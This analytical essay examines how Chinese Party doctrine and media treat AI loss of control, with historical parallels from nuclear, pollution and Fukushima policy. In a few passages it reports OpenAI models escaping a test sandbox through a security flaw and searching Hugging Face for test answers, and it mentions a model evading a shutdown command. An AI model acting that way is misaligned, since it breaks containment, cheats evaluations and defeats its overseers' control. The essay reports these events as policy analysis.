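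The AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2024. According to a Reuters explainer that NDTV published in September 2026, this was the first such framework in China to include an explicit scenario for a future loss of control. The drafters thought it could not be ruled out that AI might do the following:

1. obtain outside resources without anyone's instruction;
2. copy itself;
3. become aware of itself;
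4. seek power;
5. compete with humans for control.

Western researchers have described most of these steps for years. Self-awareness differs from the rest because none of them requires it. Including it may lead readers who believe that machines cannot be conscious to dismiss the whole scenario as impossible.

The official English version omits the hedge in the Chinese text and says only that "there is a risk" of these things, so foreign readers saw a firmer warning than Chinese readers did. Both versions list the scenario last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The drafters seem to have considered it a remote possibility that they ought to record.

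China's leaders used more general language in 2025. At Davos in January, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared AI to a car on a motorway whose driver will not accelerate confidently without working brakes. In April, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI and said that the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He repeated the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" from the 2018 study session. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July, lists "safe and controllable" among its principles but does not describe how anyone might lose control.

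The regulators' expanded framework of September 2025 was more specific. It said that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathered resources, copied itself and sought power. A sudden leap is more serious because it could take a system past safeguards built for a weaker version, while gradual improvement gives operators time to notice odd behaviour and add safeguards. The framework also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of AI governance, whereas loss of control had previously come at the end of a list of dangers.

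Counting mentions of "loss of control" (*shikong*) is also misleading here, because the same framework uses the term for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" beside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, a Chinese usage that would cover an agent deleting the wrong files.

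The expert interpretation later published on the regulator's website resolves the ambiguity in at least one sentence. According to Reuters' description of it, the principle was meant to guard against losses of control that threaten human survival and development. The interpretation does not bind the regulator, but the regulator published it as a guide to its own framework, which it probably would not have done if the subject were forbidden.

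### After OpenAI's models broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, Chinese writers could discuss loss of control as something that had happened.

On *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, Zhong Yan described the incident as a long-held fear that had finally come true. OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to test how well the models could attack computer systems, but had not given them direct internet access. The models got out through a security flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and searched for it. Zhong compared them to a candidate who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers.

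Zhong then explained the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paper clips and which ends up using the whole planet for them. Such a system has no malice and removes obstacles only because they are in its way. Zhong also said that thousands of small steps, each harmless in itself, could add up to something the system's designers never imagined. His account is more convincing than the framework's because it doesn't require a machine to become self-aware.

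Zhong was more cautious when discussing human survival. He attributed the idea that AI threatens it to Elon Musk, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control. He also quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that people project their own urge to dominate onto machines. Zhong himself said only that there was a "growing" view that loss of control was a real risk. He rejected the option of not developing AI and blamed the incident on America's market-driven approach.

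*People's Daily* published a commentary by Meng Fanzhe on 6 August. He stated as fact that the models had gone out of control and carried out every step of an intrusion without instructions. He repeated that AI must always remain under human control, and noted that Hugging Face's engineers had used a Chinese open-source model to investigate the break-in. At least when the AI was American, the claim that people could lose control of it could now be printed in the Party's main newspaper.

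Theoretical articles from just before the disclosure have a different tone. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in a magazine published by *Qiushi* that panic about machines replacing people was one of several misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Wen Ping, in a *Qiushi* commentary on 15 July, demanded that technology always remain a tool. A few articles are not enough to show that the incident changed anyone's mind, though it did make the subject harder to treat as science fiction.

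This section includes Chen Yixin's September 2026 article on American models and China's infrastructure mainly because readers might mistake it for a warning about AI escaping human control. In a *Qiushi* article that April, which Trivium China (2026) summarised, he had written of AI's "tremendous impact" on "future warfare and human civilization". He was discussing how armies had used AI to choose targets in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, though the phrase sounds existential out of context. Chen was concerned about enemies using AI weapons, which would still be under human control.

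Until the autumn, Chinese media usually left it to foreigners and scientists to say that AI could cause human extinction. On 10 September *Global Times* reported on a "doomsday warning" by Anthropic researchers, who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The article, translated by Cowhig, attributes the warning to the researchers throughout. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist, had gone further in an interview with *People's Daily* (2026), saying that slowing down slightly was better than leading humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. Neither newspaper itself asserted that extinction was possible.

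### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

*Qiushi* printed the strongest warning so far in mid-November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, and that nobody would be able to correct those goals once AI systems had improved their successors beyond what people could follow.

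Parts of this warning had appeared earlier. The standards body had included recursive self-improvement in September, and the expert on the regulator's website had mentioned survival before that. But *Qiushi*, the journal officials read to learn how theory applies to policy, published the whole sequence.

The article's Chinese term is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst". Translators more often render the English "intelligence explosion" as *zhineng baozha*, using the ordinary word for an explosion, while *baofa* is also used for volcanic eruptions and epidemic outbreaks. A Chinese reader could therefore take the article to be about a rapid surge in AI's abilities from any cause, even without AI systems building their own successors. The choice of translation affects the article's account of how the danger would arise, but not its warning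 about conflicting goals and human survival.

Sheehan, in a comment relayed by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A comparison with earlier texts supports his claim. Xi's speeches rank higher but do not mention extinction. Zhong's July article appeared on the journal's website rather than in the journal itself, and it attributed the warning about survival to Musk.

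Other readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article's weight depends partly on its byline. A scholar's essay would show only that the editors consider the subject acceptable, while an article published in the journal's own name would be better evidence of what the Party's theorists think. Neither can set policy, which requires a decision by the leadership or a rule from a ministry.

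The article's content also supports the cautious reading, because it named a danger to all of humanity but did not call for slowing AI development. Its author may believe that better safeguards will be enough, or may have known that the editors would reject a call to slow down.

Zhang Hongshi's *People's Daily* article, which appeared about two weeks later, is modest further evidence that *Qiushi* had not announced a new official line. The article is about keeping AI safe and controllable. It describes monitoring, testing, emergency drills and human backup for high-risk systems, but does not mention human survival. If there had been a new line, an ambitious provincial official writing on that subject would have had a good reason to repeat it. But two weeks is a short time, and *People's Daily* may have accepted the article before the *Qiushi* text appeared.

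Leading Chinese developers openly pursue AI self-improvement, a process the Party's theory journal has warned about. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

### The Chinese record of the Xi–Trump meeting

The article came out in *Qiushi* a few days before Xi met President Trump on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The date alone is weak evidence that the article was meant as a signal to Washington, because *Qiushi* appears twice a month and its issues of May and July also came out in the middle of the month.

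The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. The agreement Bessent described resembles the 2024 Lima agreement and concerns the use of AI in war. "Guardrails" could include protection against runaway systems, but Trump's remark leaves that unclear.

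Chinese officials had been similarly guarded after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. Trump had just renamed AI "super intelligence" in official American communications, and he said that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reported the foreign ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction.

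That polite reply is not evidence that Beijing accepts the possibility of superintelligence, because Trump's label covers all AI, even photo-sorting programs. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both announced it. The channel would be useful if a system escaped, and it doesn't require either government to say whether it believes an escape could end humanity.

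## Which parts of doctrine make room for safety language?

Officials who want to warn about AI can use several Party formulas for talking about danger. Party leaders devised them mainly with financial crises, unrest and foreign pressure in mind, but the formulas are broad enough to cover an AI system that nobody can control.

### Development and security together

The formula "coordinating development and security" replaced two earlier orders of priority. According to Huang Dahui and Wang Yuehe, two security scholars at Renmin University, China's strategy put security first after 1949, when the country was preparing for war, and development first once the market reforms began. Xi explained the current idea at a 2016 cybersecurity meeting, several years before the phrase became common in the Chinese press. He said that security was the precondition of development, development was the guarantee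 of security, and the two had to advance in step.

The formula lets an official raise a danger without seeming to oppose growth. A Marxist can hear a warning about AI as an objection to developing the productive forces, so the official presents it as advice on how to develop AI, by warning that unsafe AI will not develop for long.

Xi has used the formula to talk about loss of control. A September 2026 review in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, quotes him asking a Politburo study session early that year for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for preparation against new risks such as *jishu shikong*, "technology out of control". The AI Safety Governance Framework also uses *shikong* for loss of control, and the magazine applies the word to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Xi, however, was talking about technology in general,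 and he listed the risk alongside ethical lapses and misuse of data.

The formula doesn't specify which goal takes priority when development and security conflict. People who want stricter rules can quote the part about security, and people who think that failing to develop is the greatest threat can quote the part about development.

### The holistic view of national security

In November 2013 Xi argued that China needed a National Security Commission because reform could not advance without security and stability. At the commission's first meeting, on 15 April 2014, he presented the "holistic view of national security" and listed eleven kinds of security, including military, cultural, ecological and technological security. Officials have since added others, among them AI. In its 2025 proposals for the five-year plan, the Central Committee listed AI among the "emerging fields" in which China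 must strengthen its security, alongside biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea.

This makes room for warnings about AI in the security agencies' work and gives theorists a reason to act early. Zhang Lina and Xie Xinshui apply the "Collingridge dilemma" to the emerging fields in a June 2026 article in *Guangming Daily*. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to predict its effects on society. By the time the harm is clear, it is hard to control because the technology is already widespread.

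The dilemma is a strong argument for restricting an AI system that might escape control, even before the evidence is complete. Zhang and Xie recommend better monitoring, new laws and "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new products under limited conditions. A sandbox is a sensible way to test delivery drones, but it is less reassuring for a system that might escape, because the regulator has to assume that the trial will stay contained.

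The holistic view also ranks the things that the state protects. The government's white paper on national security of May 2025 calls the people's security the purpose of the work but puts political security first, which means above all the Party's rule and the socialist system. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, kept to that ranking in his September 2026 article on AI. United Daily News lists his six threats:

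1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more powerful.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to it.
5. AI develops faster than laws and ethical norms can adapt.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

World Journal observed that Chen seemed more worried about foreign subversion than about AI escaping control. It also quoted Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian mission. This reading is fair to Chen, whose ministry catches spies, but less fair to the holistic view, which also covers nuclear and biological security, where an accident can be as deadly as an attack.

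### Preparing for the worst

*Dixian siwei*, or "bottom-line thinking", means working out the worst that could happen, deciding what must not happen, and preparing for it. In January 2019 Xi called provincial and ministerial leaders to Beijing for a special study session on the subject, where he asked for early warning of technological dangers and faster legislation on AI, gene editing and self-driving vehicles. In May 2023 he told the National Security Commission to practise *jixian siwei*, "extreme-case thinking", as well. The meeting also called for better security governance of AI, though Xi was probably thinking more about conflict with the United States than about losing control of AI.

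Of all the formulas, this one is closest to how people who worry about extinction reason. An official who uses it only has to show that AI could escape control and that the result would be terrible, not that an escape is likely.

A recent example is a front-page article in *Study Times* from late November 2026 by Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research centre with ties to the Ministry of State Security. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu wrote that AI, quantum computing and gene editing advance exponentially while laws, ethical norms and supervision adapt slowly, so risks accumulate where no rules exist yet. Fu also warned that because economic, financial and information systems depend on one another, a single cyberattack or false report can start a chain reaction far larger than the original incident. Fu wanted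 Party and state leaders to prepare for the worst possible scenarios.

If technology is running ahead of institutions, a government can speed up the institutions or slow down the technology. Fu proposes only the first. He wants faster legislation, stronger central Party leadership, less dependence on foreign technology, and a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time.

The AI dangers in Hoje Macau's account of the article are deepfakes, psychological manipulation and biased algorithms, none of which requires a system to escape its operators' control. The article is therefore weak evidence that Fu counts runaway AI among the worst cases, though it is good evidence that officials can now discuss AI in worst-case terms.

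### The people and mankind

The Central Committee adopted "people-centred development" in October 2015. The phrase means that growth is for the people's benefit, so officials should judge it by how people live as well as by output. Texts on AI often use *ren*, "human beings", instead of *renmin*, "the people", which is a political term for those the Party claims to represent. *Ren* includes everyone and can be contrasted with machines, so it is more useful for saying that humans must stay in charge.

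In June 2026, the editors of *Red Flag Manuscript*, a magazine that *Qiushi* publishes, used people-centred language to call for upholding people's position as the "subject" in relation to AI. But the first essay in the same feature, by Yang Jianlei, treats AI as a tool that frees people from dull and dangerous work. A writer can thus use people-centred language to demand human control or to assure readers that people already have it.

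The last formula, "a community with a shared future for mankind", means that the fates of countries are so closely linked that none can prosper or be safe alone. It appeared in Hu Jintao's report to the 2012 Party Congress. Xi then made it central to his foreign policy, and it entered the Party constitution in 2017 and the state constitution in 2018. His 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative applied the idea to AI by calling AI governance a common task that "bears on the future of humanity".

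In November 2026, the Ministry of State Security traced a closely related idea, common security, to Marx. In a commentary summarised in UA.News' *Chinese intelligence warns against absolute security*, the ministry argued that the growth of the productive forces binds humanity ever more closely together, so no country can make itself absolutely secure at the expense of others. The commentary was about international security in general, but its reasoning applies easily to AI. If the productive forces tie countries together, an AI system that escapes in one country endangers the rest. A theorist could argue this and still believe that technology drives history.

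In practice, "shared future" often refers to shared benefits. For example, *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* interview with the AI scientist Gong Ke, has an editor's note about the shared future and discusses fairer development and the digital divide.

### One warning, restated five ways

Suppose a ministry official agrees that "AI could escape control and end humanity, so its development should slow." The versions below are invented but keep to the kind of wording officials already use.

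| Formula | The warning restated | What survives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating development and security | While speeding up AI innovation, China must prepare for loss of control and build monitoring, early warning and emergency response. | Loss of control; state action | Extinction; the slowdown |
| Holistic view of national security | Loss of control of AI could spread to every field of national security, so ministries must prevent it together under the Party's leadership. | Loss of control; wide damage; state action | Humanity, which becomes the nation; the slowdown |
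| Bottom-line and extreme-case thinking | Officials must prepare for the worst case, in which AI escapes control and threatens human survival, and must hold the line against it. | The whole danger; state action | The slowdown; the chance that preparation fails |
| People-centred development | AI must serve human beings, protect their lives and always remain under their control. | Human control; the value of human life | The prediction that control could fail; the slowdown |
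| Shared future for mankind | Loss of control of AI would threaten all mankind, so all countries must strengthen its governance together. | The whole danger; joint action | The slowdown; any fault of China's own |

Party doctrine leaves room for warnings about the dangers of AI. An official could combine the third and fifth versions to warn of human extinction in entirely orthodox language, much as *Qiushi* did in November 2026. Calls for monitoring and state action fit even more easily, because they give ministries more work and authority.

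No version includes a slowdown, although the formulas don't strictly forbid one. A bottom line is a point where someone must stop, so an official could use it to justify halting a particular system. Gao Wen, who warned of a catastrophic intelligence explosion in a 2021 paper, took roughly this position at a forum in Hong Kong. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes him as saying that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

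That exception could be large. Dario Amodei had by then proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some of the systems he wanted to slow might also rewrite their own goals. But it is hard to know when a system belongs in Gao's category. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a rule against only the dangerous systems may apply too late, and to act in time regulators would have to slow some systems that turn out to be harmless.

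A danger that no government can manage is harder to express in Party language. The Party's usual phrase for dealing with major risks is *fangfan huajie*, "prevent and defuse", which implies that officials can defuse them. Some security theorists are more modest about what officials can control. Qi Haotian of Peking University argued in 2023 that the holistic view of national security requires a balance between too little intervention and the pursuit of absolute security, and he warned against making control absolute. Xi said in 2016 that cybersecurity is relative rather than absolute.

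The doctrine's acceptance that security is never complete is sensible for hacking, where perfect protection would cost too much and a victim can recover. It is a poor guide to extinction risk, because a government that accepts a small remaining risk each year may eventually face a failure it cannot repair. The doctrine has no standard phrase for a risk so bad that a government should refuse to take it at all.

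Doctrine leaves the least room for saying that the Party itself could fail. Zhang Yuxuan, a lecturer in public administration, wrote in September 2026 that China's system is the fundamental basis for meeting "all" risks and challenges. In the same article, Zhang acknowledged that some places buy emergency supplies and neglect their upkeep, write response plans without rehearsing them, and inspect for risks mainly to leave a paper trail. An official could therefore say that a city was unprepared for an AI accident, but it would be much more dangerous to say that the central leadership had approved a technology it could not control.

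### Who owns a disaster?

Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale Law School, explains in an essay for The Ideas Letter why that last admission is so difficult. He starts from Xi's statement that "the Party leads everything". In Western countries, he argues, politicians and companies can attribute the social effects of AI to markets, technical complexity or foreign competition. A Party that claims to lead everything has no such excuse, so it is responsible for whatever AI does to Chinese society. Bequelin adds that Chinese politics therefore treats AI as an instrument and not as an uncontrollable force.

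The Party's authority over AI gives it a strong motive to prevent a disaster. If a Chinese AI system shut down a power grid, citizens could ask why the government had licensed it, and Xi's demands for controllable AI would make the question more embarrassing. Chen's first recommendation for AI security was to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. Having claimed that authority for the Party, he can't easily argue that safety is the responsibility of companies.

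The same ownership gives the Party a motive to deny that control could fail. A machine that could act against everyone's instructions would be something the Party does not lead. An engineer who reports that a model evaded a shutdown command is also reporting that his superiors have lost control of it, so each of them has a reason to call the evasion a software fault before passing the report up. The motive is weaker when the model is American, which may be one reason Chinese media wrote so freely about the OpenAI model's escape.

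These motives can operate at the same time. A ministry can prepare for loss of control in private while its spokesmen tell the public that the technology is controllable. That would be better than not preparing, but secrecy also reduces safety, because other laboratories can't learn from unreported accidents and foreign governments can't prepare for a system spreading towards them if they don't know about it.

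Bequelin's argument has limits. He was writing mainly about surveillance and social control, where the state does use AI as an instrument. The Party can also disown a failure by punishing a company or a local official. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 described AI whose goals nobody could correct, so the idea of an uncontrollable AI now appears in authoritative Chinese writing.

Someone can believe that AI is controllable and still acknowledge its risks. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He compared it with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and urged that developers be required to report incidents. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong. For AI, mandatory reporting would help most if it also covered failures that embarrass the people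 who approved the system.

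## How did Communist doctrine deal with earlier dangers from technology and growth?

In 1954, Communist leaders in Moscow began arguing about whether the hydrogen bomb could end human history before socialism won. The argument later helped split the Soviet and Chinese parties. China's leaders have since had to respond to poisonous air, a reactor accident in Japan and a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

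### Malenkov's sentence about civilisation

Marxist-Leninists of Stalin's time believed that imperialism caused wars and was destroyed by them. The First World War had brought the Bolsheviks to power, and Communists had come to rule central Europe and China after the Second. Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, concluded in 1949 that a third world war would be "the grave" of world capitalism, as Time's *Communists the Peace Lovers* reported.

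Malenkov became premier when Stalin died in 1953. On 12 March 1954 he told voters that a new war fought with modern weapons would mean "the destruction of world civilisation". Time's *The Cold War* observed that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that only the capitalist world would perish.

His sentence was a problem for the theory because, if a war could destroy everyone, the victory of communism was no longer certain. French diplomats described this problem in a survey for their NATO allies, *Communist Statements on Atomic Warfare* (1955). They thought Party members who feared total destruction might lose their fighting spirit and come to terms with the other side.

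Malenkov's colleagues made him retreat within weeks. In late April he told one chamber of the Soviet legislature that any aggressor "would be crushed", while Nikita Khrushchev, the Party's first secretary, told the other that such a war would end in the collapse of capitalism. Historians usually describe this as Malenkov's own retreat to the old line, though Time's report attributes the words about capitalism to Khrushchev.

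Despite his retreat, the Soviet Central Committee decided on 31 January 1955 to remove him as premier, mainly for weak leadership and for his ties to Lavrenti Beria, the executed head of the secret police. But in its decree the committee also called his remark about civilisation "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", according to Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). The committee said such talk made people passive and so helped the imperialists, who were trying to frighten them with atomic blackmail.

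Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov used Marxist theory to reject Malenkov's claim that a war would destroy civilisation. In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), he reminded the meeting that Marx had predicted the triumph of communism. He drew laughter by saying that a Communist who expected a war to finish off civilisation as well as capitalism had his head on the wrong end of his body. It was a bad argument, because Molotov was using a theory of history to settle a question about physics. He also complained that the Italian Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti had started repeating Malenkov's claim.

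Other Communists then corrected themselves. Maurice Thorez, the French Party's leader, wrote to a Communist newspaper that its special issue on atomic war was exaggerated. In March 1955 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet head of state, dismissed "fairy tales about the end of world civilisation".

### What made the danger sayable in Moscow

Ten months later Voroshilov told his colleagues that nuclear war would kill everyone within a few generations. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) traces how the Soviet leadership changed its mind.

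Much of the evidence had been available to leaders from the start. In 1953 an American magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, on sale in New York, became a top-secret document with 23 readers in Moscow. On 1 April 1954 Khrushchev received a paper by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues. It predicted that massive use of atomic weapons would annihilate the warring states. Khrushchev's son wrote in a memoir that his father telephoned Kurchatov, who said the paper understated the danger.

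When Khrushchev told Party members in February 1955 that war would end capitalism but not civilisation, he had already heard the opposite from Kurchatov, the country's leading expert. He may not have believed Kurchatov yet, but he also wanted to remove his rival Malenkov and could use Malenkov's statement against him. His public denial is therefore poor evidence of what he thought privately.

On 22 November 1955, the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb. Although the designers had reduced its power, it destroyed almost everything within five kilometres and had visible effects up to 400 kilometres away. Craig and Radchenko write that the test excited and horrified the leaders.

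By then Malenkov was out of office, so Khrushchev could agree with him without helping him. Khrushchev also had a way to fit the danger into the theory. In his report to the Party Congress of February 1956, he argued that the socialist countries had become strong enough to stop the imperialists from starting a war, and that war was therefore no longer inevitable. This revised Lenin but kept the Party in charge of events. A Communist could now say that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everybody, as long as he added that socialism could prevent it.

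Craig and Radchenko conclude that after 1956 Khrushchev still threatened and blustered, and went to the brink of war over Berlin and Cuba, but was always determined to avoid nuclear war. His new belief did not stop him from building missiles.

### Mao and the half that would remain

Mao Zedong did not accept the new Soviet view. On 18 November 1957 he spoke in Moscow to delegates from 68 Communist and workers' parties. In the Russian record, translated as *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (1957), he estimates that a nuclear war could kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then says this is probably too low. He recalls telling Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, that if half of humanity died, "the other half will still remain, but imperialism will be destroyed completely". The whole world would be socialist, he said, and the population would recover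 within a century.

The passage is less bloodthirsty in context. Mao called the prospect "very scary", said the imperialists would be to blame, and wanted fifteen years of peace for China to build its industry. He was also trying to stop his allies from giving in to threats.

Mao introduced his estimate of how many people would survive a war by saying that one must always take the worst case into account. This is almost the same principle as *dixian siwei*, the "bottom-line thinking" that Xi now asks of officials. The principle only works if the person using it is willing to imagine a bad enough outcome. Mao's worst case still left 1.35 billion survivors, and he gave no reason for thinking that a war would not kill more people.

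The Chinese Party turned this outlook into doctrine with Hongqi's *Long Live Leninism* (1960). *Hongqi* ("Red Flag") was the Central Committee's journal of theory, which *Qiushi* replaced in 1988. The article attacked Josip Broz Tito, the Yugoslav leader, who had said that Marx and Lenin did not foresee atomic bombs. Its reply goes roughly like this:

1. Marx and Lenin welcomed new technology because it prepares the way for social revolution.
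2. A class society must judge a technology by which class controls it. Socialist countries use atomic energy for peaceful construction, and imperialist countries use it for aggression.
3. The masses, and not technology, determine the fate of mankind.
4. If the imperialists start a nuclear war, they will destroy themselves. The result will not be "the so-called annihilation of mankind".
5. On the ruins, the victorious people will build a civilisation thousands of times higher than capitalism.

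Hongqi also called for a ban on nuclear weapons and said that China opposed imperialist wars because they impose enormous sacrifices. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the other premises. A class analysis can help to explain who would start a war, but not the effects of fallout. Lan made the same mistake when he treated socialism as a reason not to worry much about AI.

The Soviet Central Committee replied in an open letter of 14 July 1963, available in English on the Marxists Internet Archive. It wrote that "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions", since it kills everybody within range and would kill millions of workers for every monopolist. The committee asked who would build the beautiful future if the exploiters and the exploited both lay under the ruins.

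That was a good Marxist reply to a Marxist argument, and it applies almost unchanged to an AI system that ignores all instructions.

The Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the effect of fear. Their 1955 decree claimed that talk of the end of civilisation made people passive, but their 1963 letter to Beijing said that the truth about nuclear war "mobilizes the will and energy of the masses". They did not completely abandon the old promise. The letter also says that if the imperialists did start a war, the peoples would sweep capitalism away and bury it.

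Chinese leaders defended their view of imperialism as a "paper tiger" after Khrushchev warned that the tiger had nuclear teeth. They answered that Communists should despise the enemy strategically and take full account of him tactically, as NZPA-Reuter's *China Defends Its ‘Paper Tiger’ Thesis* reported in March 1963.

Their conduct fits the second half of that slogan better than the first. China tested its own atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, and in the announcement it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades afterwards it kept a much smaller arsenal than either superpower. This was less reckless than *Long Live Leninism* alone would suggest.

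### Deng changes the forecast

On 4 June 1985, Deng Xiaoping told the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, that the leadership had dropped its belief that world war was inevitable and close. He now thought China could probably count on a fairly long period without one. China would cut its army by a million men and could spend the savings on economic development.

Deng said that only the United States and the Soviet Union could fight a world war, and that neither dared to start one because each could destroy the other. He added that the two countries probably could not destroy mankind, although they could make a terrible mess of the world.

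This remark shows how far the Chinese revision went. Deng replaced a false forecast of war with a better one because China needed peace to grow. He did not adopt Malenkov's claim that a technology might end civilisation. The Soviet Party had punished Malenkov for that claim, but within two years it accepted in substance that nuclear weapons posed an existential risk. The Chinese Party could stop teaching that war was inevitable without ever deciding whether humanity would survive one.

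Deng made it easier for Chinese theorists to borrow the Soviet argument today. When he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1989, he said that both sides had spoken a lot of empty words in their old quarrel. A theorist who writes that runaway AI would endanger people of every class is therefore less likely to seem to be defending the views for which the Party condemned Khrushchev.

### Cleaner air and more coal

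Chinese officials first treated pollution much as *Hongqi* had treated the bomb. Qu Geping, who later headed the country's environmental agency, recalled that in the early 1970s many people thought that a socialist system could not produce pollution and that saying otherwise smeared socialism. In 1972 people fell ill from eating contaminated fish from a reservoir that supplied Beijing with water. The government held its first national conference on environmental protection the following year.

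Growth still came first for the next three decades. The phrase *ecological civilisation* first appeared in a Party Congress report in October 2007, under Hu Jintao, who had already criticised wasteful growth in his "Scientific Outlook on Development". The phrase means a stage of society in which people produce and consume no more than nature can bear. The Party added it to its own constitution in 2012, and the state constitution has included it since 2018.

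Xi's contribution began in August 2005, when he was Party secretary of Zhejiang province and visited Yucun, a village that had closed its quarries and cement works because of the damage they did. He praised the decision and said that "lucid waters and lush mountains" are themselves mountains of gold and silver. In Kazakhstan in September 2013, he gave a fuller version with three parts:

- China wants both green mountains and gold mountains.
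- It would rather have the green mountains than the gold ones.
- The green mountains *are* gold mountains.

The middle part is the most important for AI because it establishes which goal takes priority when they conflict. It shows that a general secretary can explicitly put a limit above growth. The last part removes the conflict by presenting protecting nature as a way to get rich. This part became the standard slogan and entered the Party constitution in 2017. Laruelle argues that in this formula the contradiction between ecology and prosperity disappears because the Party declares it governable, and nobody has to resolve it.

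Officials acted on air pollution more because of smog than because of philosophy. In January 2013 the monitor at the American embassy in Beijing gave readings far above the top of its scale. The main danger was PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. That September the State Council ordered Beijing to cut its annual average PM2.5 level to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre by 2017, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution.

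| | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average PM2.5 in Beijing (micrograms per cubic metre) | 89.5 | 30.5 |
| Coal-fired generating capacity in China (gigawatts) | About 800 | Nearly 1,200 |
| Coal's share of Chinese electricity | About three-quarters | A little under three-fifths |

Beijing met its target, with an average of 58 in 2017. In 2024 its air was still six times dirtier than the World Health Organization recommends, but pollution had fallen by about two-thirds in eleven years. That is a remarkable success, and a government that cared only about output would not have achieved it.

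Coal power grew anyway. Officials had targeted air pollution by fitting power stations with filters, closing small boilers and moving some heavy industry away from Beijing, but they had not decided to give up coal. In April 2021 Xi told foreign leaders that China would strictly control new coal power projects. Serious electricity shortages followed that autumn, and in October he told oil workers that China must hold its "energy rice bowl" in its own hands. Two research groups, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, found that construction began on 94.5 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, the most since 2015.

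Renewable energy expanded faster still, which is why coal's share fell. But when electricity ran short, officials set aside a stated limit on coal and defended the new plants in the name of security. The security half of "coordinating development and security" may therefore not restrain AI, since officials can use national security to argue for more of a dangerous technology as easily as for less.

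### Nineteen months without new reactors

China came closest to halting a strategic technology after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. At the time, China had 13 reactors in operation and about twice as many under construction, the largest reactor-building programme in the world.

On 16 March, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting that suspended approval of new nuclear plants, including those already in preparation. The Council ordered safety inspections of all existing reactors and building sites. It also said that the development of nuclear power must "put safety first". This wording gives safety priority, unlike the phrase "coordinating development and security".

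The accident had happened in Japan and its radiation had harmed nobody in China, so Chinese leaders could have blamed Japanese capitalism and carried on. They probably acted because China was building the same kind of technology along its own coast and because the public was frightened. That week, shoppers in many Chinese cities emptied the shelves of salt, mistakenly believing that the iodine in it would protect them.

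The suspension ended on 24 October 2012, when the State Council approved new plans for nuclear safety and development. It allowed a few coastal projects, required them to meet the newest safety standards, and ruled out inland plants until at least 2015. Approvals stayed slow and irregular for several years, then sped up. The government approved 11 reactors in 2024, more than in any year since the accident, but inland plants were still on hold.

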